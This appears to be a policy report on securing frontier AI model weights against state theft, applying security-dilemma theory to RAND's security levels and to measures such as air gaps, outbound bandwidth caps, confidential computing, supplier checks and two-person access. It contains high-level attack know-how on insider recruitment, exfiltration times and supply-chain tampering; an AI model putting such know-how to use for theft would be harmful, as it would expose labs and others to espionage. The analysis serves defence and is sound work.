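# Telling protective AI lab security apart from intelligence gathering

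## What are AI labs protecting, and why could protection alarm another country?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI models. They guard those models against theft with measures that range from locked buildings and staff vetting to, in principle, breaking into attackers' computers. A rival state, meaning a government that competes with the lab's home country, sees some of this from outside and has to judge whether the lab is only protecting its property or is also collecting intelligence and preparing attacks. It may judge wrongly. International relations scholars have studied this kind of misreading between armed states for decades, calling it the security dilemma, but hardly anyone has applied their work to AI labs.

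### What a thief would get

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well, so the file holds what the model has learned. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight theft supplies most of the field's vocabulary, put a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. That much data is hard to copy out over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a few hard drives.

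Such a file costs far more to make than to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the cost of data and research. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who steals the weights also needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which RAND thinks a thief might work out from the weights themselves. Those models are long outdated, but the cost gap explains why someone who copies one file can get most of what the developer paid for.

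Customers reach a model through the lab's own servers, so the lab can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can't also supervise a stolen copy this way, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass the model on.

Stolen model weights carry most of the value, but they come without the staff, data and methods that will produce the next model. Because models become outdated within months, this should limit the damage from a theft. It will limit the damage less as AI takes over AI research. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for the top level of RAND's scale, takes as a primary use case a lab that is close to fully automating its research and development. Anyone who copied that lab's weights would also gain much of its capacity to do research.

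### RAND's scale

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights. Many are routine, such as tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others are acts of espionage or war, such as bribing staff, planting a job candidate, tapping a line, breaking in armed or taking over the site with military force. The experts then estimated how feasible each route is for each of five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. These estimates shaped the five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A safeguard generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it is meant to block.

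| Level | Operations it should stop | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
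| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the strongest cyber powers | The few most capable states, a handful of times |

The step from SL3 to SL4 adds governments to the attackers a lab must defend against. Eight of the 38 attack routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to reach it.

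RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because the upper levels are so uncertain, SL5 is best read as a design target.

### How exposed the labs are

In December 2026, the leading American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, still fell short of the security levels meant to stop state attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both labs at SL3 or just below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact level, but the overall finding largely stands, because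 Anthropic's own risk report from August had put state attackers with novel techniques "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

Stronger security could slow the work on new models. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, lists three measures: isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen also wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The usual remedy for weak security therefore brings a lab closer to its own country's intelligence services.

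The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. Press coverage a year later still treats such theft as a danger rather than something that has happened. RAND, however, counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, and points to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

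A developer can also imitate a model without touching the file, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms of doing this across millions of exchanges, probably with their government's awareness. Distillation is not weight theft in the strict sense, because the weights stay where they are, but RAND still includes it in its list of 38 since its study covers mimicry as well as copying.

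The absence of known thefts of model weights is only weakly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. That falls far short of stealing model weights, but a state intelligence service would start with far more people and money.

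### The security dilemma

The labs have good reasons to improve their defences, but doing so may make other countries feel less safe. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Before 1914, Britain imported much of its food and kept a large navy to guard the sea routes, but the same ships could blockade Germany. Germany built a battle fleet, and Britain responded by building more ships. Historians still disagree about how much of the German programme came from fear and how much from ambition, and the British government could not be sure at the time either. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that much depends on whether an observer can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

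Carried over to AI labs, the spiral would run like this:

1. A lab fears theft by a foreign state. It hardens its network, hires people with intelligence experience, accepts government help and starts to follow the hacker groups that target it.
2. The rival state notices some of this. It sees guards, secrecy and new ties to spy agencies, but it cannot see what they are for.
3. Officials there plan for the worse reading. They order more spying on the lab, to find out what it is doing, and put their own AI companies under tighter protection.
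4. The lab detects the extra spying, takes it as proof that its first fear was right, and goes further than before, perhaps into the attackers' own computers.

Each side can act in good faith throughout. Part of the first step is already documented, since RAND's benchmark for SL4 says labs should use security testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. The lack of visibility in the second step is also real, because a lab that published all its defences would help thieves. For instance, Anthropic's first Risk Report has an appendix on model weight security, and even the title of the appendix before it is redacted.

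The last two steps are conjecture. Nobody seems to have documented such a sequence around an AI lab. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. This shows a government willing to retaliate, but it was responding to possible limits on its own industry rather than to another country's security measures, so it is weak evidence that protecting a lab could start a spiral.

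A theory about weapons may not fit AI. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, although it could include an arms race in military uses. The same review describes a 2022 model that combines the security dilemma of nuclear rivalry with features of a patent race. That combination seems to suit lab security, because the weights are a commercial product, a source of scientific progress and possibly a weapon. A rival that sees them being protected has to guess which of these the lab's government cares about most.

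### Three different fears

A rival country may fear that a lab, or the government behind it, will spy on it, sabotage it, or leave it behind. A measure that calms one of these fears may not ease another.

Spying means taking information, which leaves the target's machines working as before. Sabotage means changing, damaging or stopping something. In security engineers' terms, spying breaks confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), while sabotage breaks integrity (outsiders cannot alter the data), availability (the system runs when its owner needs it), or both. The labs worry about both spying and sabotage. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, defines security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. The two are much harder to tell apart in a live network than in a definition, because an intruder who has got in to read files can often delete them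 too.

A rival's fear of spying can be reasonable. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone. What the labs protect may now itself be useful for espionage. In early December 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten cryptographic systems. American authorities do not consider the threat immediate or widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Still, a foreign government that reads such news has to consider that a guarded lab might hold a way to decrypt its communications.

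*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff in which rival powers might attack each other's most dangerous AI projects. In its account, this threat gives them an incentive to become more transparent and accept verification, to lower the risk of sabotage or a preemptive strike. In such a standoff, a rival could see a lab's preparations to disrupt its attackers' servers as preparations to disrupt a competing project.

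A country can also be alarmed by falling behind, even if its rival does nothing hostile. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, quotes a judgement that the trailing state "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks", since it could see the leader's deployment of radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence. The paper also notes that espionage may let the trailing state keep pace. So a lab that makes itself theft-proof also takes away a rival's way of catching up, and a government could resent that security even if it were certain that its only purpose was protection.

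A rival's fears of spying and sabotage, unlike its fear of being left behind, depend heavily on what it believes a lab's security measures are for. Those fears would shrink if the rival could look at the measures and see correctly that none of them are used to spy on or sabotage others. It therefore matters which measures a rival can recognise as protective.

Very little published work examines why an AI lab's security might alarm another country. RAND's study and the standards that build on it cover how to prevent theft, while the strategic literature covers how states race and deter one another, with securing model weights as one of several tools. Ideas about how a defender looks to its adversary come from the study of armies and of government hacking, where Ben Buchanan argues that states break into foreign networks partly to defend their own. A lab is neither an army nor an intelligence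 service, so most claims about how its security looks from abroad are inferences from those older cases.

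## What makes a security measure look defensive or offensive?

People can usually make themselves safer without frightening anyone but criminals, for example by barring their windows or avoiding dark streets. States have a harder time because measures that protect one state can make others less secure, a problem called the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on two variables: the offense-defense balance (whether attacking or defending is easier or cheaper) and distinguishability (how well an observer can tell defensive measures from offensive ones).

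### Forts, guns and trenches

According to Jervis, attackers have the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. This depends on how much defence costs relative to attack and on whether it is better to strike first. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, arms races tend to die down, because each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one. If striking first brings an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted, because each has reason to fear that the other will move first.

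Technology and geography shift the balance between offense and defense. Rivers, mountains, forts and trenches help defenders, while mobile heavy guns help attackers. But governments act on what they believe the balance is, and they can be wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders thought a quick attack would win the next war, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis thinks that leaders who had known this would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

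A growing advantage for attackers may not always leave states worse off. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states are worst off when attackers' advantage is at intermediate levels. They must then arm heavily to deter attack, and the wars that still happen are larger, longer and more destructive. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. The argument depends on the damage wars do, so it may not apply to the theft of model weights.

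An advantage for defenders only makes the security dilemma less severe. Being able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones nearly removes it, because a state can then buy purely defensive arms and become safer without making anyone else less safe. Peaceful states can also recognise one another. They get early warning of aggression, since an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before using them, and they can agree to ban those weapons.

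Jervis calls a weapon purely defensive if it can keep the other side out but cannot enter the other side's land. Forts are the clearest example. A country that relied on forts and immovable guns, with only enough soldiers to staff them, could do little harm to its neighbours. Early-warning systems also qualify, as does Russia's broad railway gauge, which made it harder to supply any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

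Mobility makes it harder to judge whether a weapon is defensive or offensive. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they look defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns are more clearly offensive because they are good at breaking through fortifications. Most countries at the disarmament conferences between the world wars could at least agree that these were especially useful to an attacker. Jervis also considers weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive.

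### Jervis's four worlds

Combining the two variables gives four possible situations:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attack is the best protection. Europe before 1914 came close. | The security dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be fairly safe. Most periods of history look like this. |
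| Observers can tell them apart | There may be no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Jervis's example is hypothetical: both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines, and both are good at hunting submarines. | Doubly stable. Europe would have been here in the 1900s if its leaders had understood the available technology. |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because its weapons favoured defence but its leaders believed they favoured offence. A rival watching an AI lab could make a similar mistake.

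The labs' place in this table depends partly on whether attackers have the advantage in hacking. In *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance*, Huntley and Shives (2025) apply Jervis's two variables to military hacking. They report that strategists long assumed attackers had the advantage, and they consider any such verdict too simple. One set of estimates they cite suggests that defenders spend between 1.32 and 7 times as much as attackers, but another researcher handled similar data differently and got a different result.

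Attackers seem to have the advantage when labs face the strongest states, since RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the security level meant to withstand those states, was out of reach. Jervis warns that if attackers have a large enough advantage, even a peaceful state may find pure defence too expensive and buy offensive weapons instead. A lab that cannot keep a foreign intelligence service out has a similar reason to attack the service's servers.

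### Fearful states and greedy states

Jervis's theory concerns states that want only to be safe. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) distinguishes these security seekers from "greedy" states, which want to expand for reasons other than safety. Words such as "aggressive" blur this distinction, since a frightened state may also expand. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that policymakers dealing with an insecure state have to take the security dilemma into account.

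Security seekers sometimes have good reasons to buy offensive weapons. Glaser's 1997 essay lists four, building on Jervis:

- Attackers have a great advantage over defenders.
- The state has promised to protect allies.
- It may need to retake land lost at the start of a war.
- The threat of a counter-attack can deter an enemy.

So offensive weapons are evidence of greed, but not proof of it.

In his account of how rivalry spirals, Jervis observed that states often cannot infer each other's motives from their weapons and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser calls this reasoning flawed, because a state that has learned nothing new has no grounds for changing its view of a rival's motives. Assuming the worst can also lead to needlessly provocative policies. Glaser's objection concerns how governments should reason, and real ones may well do what Jervis described.

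### Can anyone classify a weapon?

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the interwar disarmament talks, thought it hopeless to try to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, because the answer for any weapon depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister agreed, saying the only way to tell was to ask about a country's intentions. The political scientist Jack Levy later made much the same objection to offense-defense theory.

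Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes offense-defense theory as a collection of hypotheses about the effects of the offense-defense balance. Those hypotheses can survive the objection that every weapon serves both purposes, because offense or defense can still have the advantage. But a rival trying to work out what an AI lab is doing needs to tell defensive measures from offensive ones, so this report has to answer the objection.

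Jervis accepts that no simple definition will work and that many cases have no answer. But he agrees with the British foreign secretary John Simon that practical people can still see that some things lie well to one side of the line, even if the line itself is not precise. Observers can also ask whether a weapon is more useful in attack or in defence.

Observers can judge whether a country's overall military posture is defensive or offensive even when they cannot judge a single weapon. Tanks can serve either purpose. German tanks led the breakthrough into France in 1940, and French tanks, properly concentrated, could have cut it off. But a country with forts, fixed guns and few tanks has a more defensive posture than one that has massed its tanks near the border.

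Jervis's closest parallel to the labs' situation is research into hunting submarines. A state could give up this research to show that it does not intend to attack a rival's missile submarines, but it may need the research to learn how the rival could find the state's own submarines. Similarly, labs that hire testers to break into their networks need people with an attacker's skills. Those skills are poor evidence of hostile intent, much weaker than a standing team with a list of foreign targets would be.

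During the late Cold War, supporters of non-offensive defence (also called nonprovocative defence) wanted to design whole armies on this principle, able to hold their own ground but not take anyone else's. These armies would typically rely on barriers and anti-tank weapons instead of large tank forces. Glaser notes that this literature followed the same basic approach as offense-defense theory, apparently without drawing on it directly. The military evidence was uncertain. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that a $20,000 missile could stop a $500,000 tank, but Jervis reports that later work cast doubt on this. In 1989, Biddle's *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* surveyed the whole literature on what makes ground forces offensive or defensive, which was still an open question. A purely defensive army also has trouble retaking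 lost ground. A lab that limits itself to its own premises and networks has the same problem, since it cannot get back weights that someone has already copied.

### Kot's study of the US-China AI race

The closest thing to a test of distinguishability in AI is a master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025). It studies "dual-use distinguishability", meaning how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This differs from telling offence from defence, because a lab's firewall is defensive whether the lab serves military or civilian users.

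Earlier work looked for the source of the ambiguity in the technology itself. Kot argues that it also depends on the country that owns the technology, especially on how far private firms answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industry are linked. This would explain why Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips troubles Washington less than China's rise does.

The thesis covers one case, American perceptions of China from the Mao era to 2025. Kot uses process tracing, following a suspected chain of causes through documents and events. He uses the strictness of American export controls to measure how threatened Washington felt. He also collected the entries on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that face export restrictions, and used a language model to sort them by the reason given for each listing.

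He finds that controls loosened when Chinese firms looked more independent and tightened when they looked less so. In the 1990s American officials believed they could separate civilian buyers from military ones. Under rules introduced in 1996, civilian buyers in China could import computers without a licence up to a power limit more than three times as high as the limit for military buyers. Officials became less confident in that separation under Xi Jinping, whose policy of military-civil fusion enlists civilian firms in modernising the armed forces. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entries listed for supporting military uses rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022 the United States restricted advanced chips for all buyers in China, civilian or military.

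The pattern fits the theory, but it is only modest evidence that distinguishability was the cause. Kot warns against generalising from a single case. Growing hostility could have produced both the tighter controls and the belief that Chinese firms serve the army, and Kot discusses whether indistinguishability might be a spurious variable. The Entity List figures are also used to measure both how suspicious Washington was and how it acted on that suspicion. In the 1980s the United States knowingly helped China's armed forces because both countries feared the Soviet Union, and telling civilian from military uses became important only after relations worsened.

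The thesis is still useful for thinking about labs, because it shows a government judging companies by the country they belong to. Beijing could judge an American lab the same way, giving more weight to its ties to Washington than to the details of its security.

### Five questions to ask of any measure

Nobody seems to have published a test for whether an AI lab's security measures look defensive. The following questions combine the ideas above.

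1. **Whose system does it touch?** This replaces Jervis's test of whether a weapon can enter enemy land. Territory is a poor guide online, where, as Huntley and Shives note, boundaries can form and dissolve in real time, so ownership has to take its place. A lock on the lab's own server room touches nobody else. A program that runs on an attacker's server does, and the server may belong to an innocent third party.

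2. **What access does it gain?** Reading a published report about a hacker group gives the lab no access to anything. Logging in to the group's server may expose its tools, its messages and files stolen from other victims.

3. **Could that access do damage?** American military terminology separates defending a network from exploiting one (collecting information) and attacking one. The separation is weaker than it sounds. The official definition of exploitation quoted by Rueter (2011), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, covers "enabling operations" as well as collection, so access gained for spying can prepare the way for something else.

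4. **Who carries it out?** Kot's indicators for companies are a reasonable start: how much of a firm's revenue comes from defence clients, how many of its executives have served in the military, and whether the state owns part of it. A rival is likely to see the same measure differently if an intelligence agency runs it.

5. **What can a rival see?** Jervis's early warning depends on states being unable to hide the weapons they are buying. Hacking tools are easy to hide, and they have to stay secret to remain effective. Huntley and Shives conclude that the benefits of distinguishability disappear when capabilities are hidden, even if the capabilities themselves would be easy to classify.

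Ownership, access and damage determine what a measure can do. A rival's judgement of the measure also depends on who is behind it and how much of it the rival can see, and that judgement can easily be wrong. A rival may find a harmless monitoring system threatening because former spies run it, or may fail to notice a dangerous intrusion.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a rival should learn from what it sees. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the state behind a lab is hostile. It then learns that the lab has an air gap, meaning that it has cut its most sensitive network off from all outside networks. Suppose too that labs in hostile and peaceful states alike would do this with probability 0.9, since both have something worth stealing. The chance that the state is hostile is now:

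(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

The rival has learned nothing about the state's motives. Now suppose that it discovers an intrusion into its own systems, and that hostile states intrude with probability 0.9 and peaceful ones with probability 0.3. The same calculation gives:

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

These numbers are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a hostile state is to produce it than a peaceful one. Jervis describes governments reasoning this way about railways and ports, which alarm the neighbours more if they have no commercial value, because a peaceful state would have little reason to want them.

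The 0.3 is the least certain figure. Peaceful states may have defensive reasons to break into a rival's network, and Ben Buchanan argues that defensive hacking is largely indistinguishable from offensive hacking. If he is right, the figure should be closer to 0.9, and an intrusion would reveal little about motive. The rival could still reasonably object to the intrusion, whatever the motive.

A harmless measure may not reassure a rival, because an aggressive actor may be just as likely to adopt it as a defensive one. Hitler built a line of forts, as Jervis points out, and so did Maginot, the French minister whose name stands for purely defensive fortification. In the same way, a rival whose suspicion was 0.8 before it saw the air gap would still be at 0.8 afterward.

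Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival can observe it. With the same invented numbers, a rival that could detect every intrusion and found none would lower its estimate from 0.5 to about 0.13. The estimate would fall only to 0.39 if the rival could detect half of all intrusions, and to 0.48 if it could detect one in ten. A lab that never touches anyone else's systems therefore does little to reassure a rival that doubts its own ability to catch intruders.

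## Which protections stay inside the lab?

Much of what a lab does to stop thieves affects only its own premises, staff, machines and networks, so a rival has little reason to complain about whose systems are touched. But these inward measures differ in which routes to the model weights they close, and in what someone could do to a rival by repurposing them.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains the most demanding version of these measures. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit started in March 2025, drafted it with help from lab security staff, data centre operators and government specialists. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. It sorts the defences into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain.

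The draft covers only measures with long lead times, since a lab can't put up a shielded building or order a new kind of chip in an emergency. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

### Locked and shielded rooms

The physical stream draws on the American government's rules for SCIFs, the rooms where officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. Any machine with a network path to protected material must be in a "Red Zone", where walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier. Red Zones have no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following a colleague in. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material inside.

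A working computer also emits faint radio signals and draws power in patterns, and a well-equipped listener nearby can recover information from both. Metal shielding and conditioned power supplies block these leaks. Racks that process protected models need 100 decibels of shielding across most radio frequencies, which lets through about one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The standard also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones.

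These rules close several of the routes on RAND's list, including break-ins, wiretaps and hidden devices. A shielded room can't affect a foreign computer, whoever uses the room. It can hide what goes on inside, so government hackers would want one too. Engineers who know how to measure leaking signals would also know how to collect them from other people's machines, but they would first have to get a receiver close to those machines.

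The task force and other experts differ on who should run such buildings. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He proposes data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to lead quarterly test attacks on important AI systems. The SL5 draft would instead have the lab's own security chief certify the rooms, though the task force isn't sure how much assurance self-certification gives. A thief would face similar physical barriers in either building, but a rival would probably find it much harder to see the government's building as a company protecting its property.

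### Air gaps

In the SL5 design, the air-gapped network can still cover several cities, because encrypted links join the lab's own sites. Each link runs through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The weights are kept deeper inside, in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building and holds the machines that train or run the protected models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write and try out code interactively. Researchers and AI systems run their experiments in the wider network outside the enclaves.

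An air gap blocks most remote attacks. For example, a hacker who can't reach the login page can do little with a stolen password. Some attacks can still get through because staff have to bring in software, data and hardware, and RAND treats getting into air-gapped networks as a separate attack route. Under the SL5 rules, outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area for automated screening, and people review what the software flags. The task force concedes that current screening can't reliably catch content that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt an AI system.

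A full air gap prevents customers from using a model over the internet, so it suits a lab that uses its best models mainly for its own research. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the task force's leaders, listed as an open question whether a lab could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. Training across several sites may also become impractical, because the lab has to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

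Air-gapped computers can't attack anyone over the internet either, which makes the air gap the closest thing a lab has to Jervis's fort with immovable guns. But a model behind the gap could still write hacking tools, and someone could carry them out on a drive. A rival therefore can't count on the air gap to stop the lab from attacking, even though the gap doesn't help it attack.

### Limits on outbound data

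Model weights take up terabytes, while most of what researchers need from a model is text. A lab can therefore slow theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Stealing the weights would take at least as long as the file size in bits divided by the cap in bits per second.

Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

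| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 46 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 463 days |

Even the slowest of these connections carries about 20,000 English words a second, at roughly six bytes a word. That is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers but far too little for a company with millions of customers.

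The SL5 draft puts the cap in hardware, so an intruder who controls all the software still can't raise it. The cap therefore works even if nobody notices the theft. The task force hasn't settled on a number and leaves each lab to choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Labs can work within a low cap by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by sending out only summary results.

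A theft could take less or more time than the table shows. A thief could compress the weights first. Storing each number in a quarter of the space would cut 93 days to about 23, though it would probably make the model somewhat worse. Using several exits at once would also shorten the theft. But a careful thief would use only part of the connection to avoid being noticed. At a tenth of its capacity, copying one terabyte would take about two and a half years, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

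A limit on outbound bandwidth does not protect small secrets. Thiergart points out that a valuable research idea can fit into a couple of lines of code. A 10-kilobyte file takes less than a tenth of a second to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It gave no figure for the limit. Its version relies partly on detecting unusual bandwidth use, so that security systems can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before being caught. It seems to be the only frontier lab that has announced a limit of this kind.

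It is hard to think of any hostile use for an outbound limit. All it can do is slow down the lab's own traffic.

### Chips that keep the weights secret

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. At that moment, anyone who controls the computer around the chip may be able to copy them. Confidential computing closes this gap by making the chip guard its own memory, even against the computer it is plugged into. In the SL5 design it works roughly like this:

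1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which gives the chip an identity that nobody can forge.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, and it keeps a record of what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record and sends it to whoever holds the weights, as proof that it is genuine and runs approved software. Engineers call this step attestation.
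4. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip shuts the host computer out of the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and does its work, then encrypts the data again before letting the host back in.

The chip should also detect physical tampering, and may respond by erasing its secrets. Such a chip would defeat a hacker who has taken over the host computer, and would make it much harder for a technician to get the secrets by opening the hardware and probing it. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the areas they considered. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module built specifically to hold weights eighth.

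Current chips don't meet the SL5 requirements. According to the task force, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host's main processor, and commercial products leave physical attacks out of their threat models. An attacker might also smuggle data out by combining operations that are each permitted. Chip makers have to add security features before they send a design to the factory, so labs need to negotiate years ahead. Nevo wants the American government to license some of its anti-tamper technology to industry, and acknowledges that the government has withheld some of it as too sensitive.

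A chip that guards its own memory threatens nobody inside the lab, but the same features could worry a rival if they appeared in chips sold abroad. A chip that accepts only software signed by its manufacturer gives the manufacturer power over what the owner can run, and a government might force the manufacturer to use that power. This concern is an inference from how the chips work, as it does not seem to appear in any source on lab security. Protections in exported chips would also no longer be an inward measure, because the chips would belong to someone else.

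### Checks on suppliers

A spy who can alter a chip at the factory may not need to break into the lab. The SL5 draft warns that a hardware backdoor could get around every other protection. Labs should keep a list of their suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and write security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. They should also test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery and check critical parts for tampering, for example with X-rays.

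These checks reach outside the lab, mostly with the supplier's agreement, but they can go further than the supplier knows. The standard reproduces guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, under which reviewers consider a supplier's foreign ownership and draw on public information and "all-source intelligence", a term that in government usage includes secret sources. A lab that buys a commercial report on a supplier is doing ordinary business, but an intelligence agency that secretly investigates a foreign chip maker for a lab is collecting intelligence, even if the only purpose is to keep bad parts out.

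Nevo's proposal would have the Commerce Department map the whole AI supply chain, including shipping routes, to find the points where someone could tamper with a delivery. If foreign companies use the same factories and shippers, the map would also show an attacker where to tamper with their deliveries. Foreign firms could also lose business if supplier checks lead the lab or its government to drop them from a list of trusted suppliers. Supply-chain security therefore stays only partly inside the lab, and a rival would have some reason to look at it more closely than at a locked door.

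### Two-person access

Many safeguards fail if one trusted employee turns against the lab. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on protected models, and two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. A lab can enforce the approval rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. The controls Anthropic announced in 2025 also include two-party authorisation for access to weights.

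Suppose a lab has 20 people with access to the weights, and that a foreign service has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them. The chance that it recruits at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The chance that the service recruits at least two employees is only about 1.7%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each recruitment is independent. That assumption understates the risk, because a service that has recruited one employee can use that person to find a second. Two people may also approve each other's requests out of habit.

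Requiring a second signature can't harm a rival. If anything, a lone employee would find it slightly harder to misuse the lab's models against someone abroad.

### Why vetting is the hard case

Background checks count as inward because they don't access any foreign computers. But the most thorough checks involve intelligence agencies, and any check on foreign ties sorts people partly by the countries they come from.

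Labs have good reason to worry about insiders. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of a Google engineer, a Chinese national. According to the indictment, he had copied trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed an engineer, who had no authority to use the room, going in to check behind the television. Police arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

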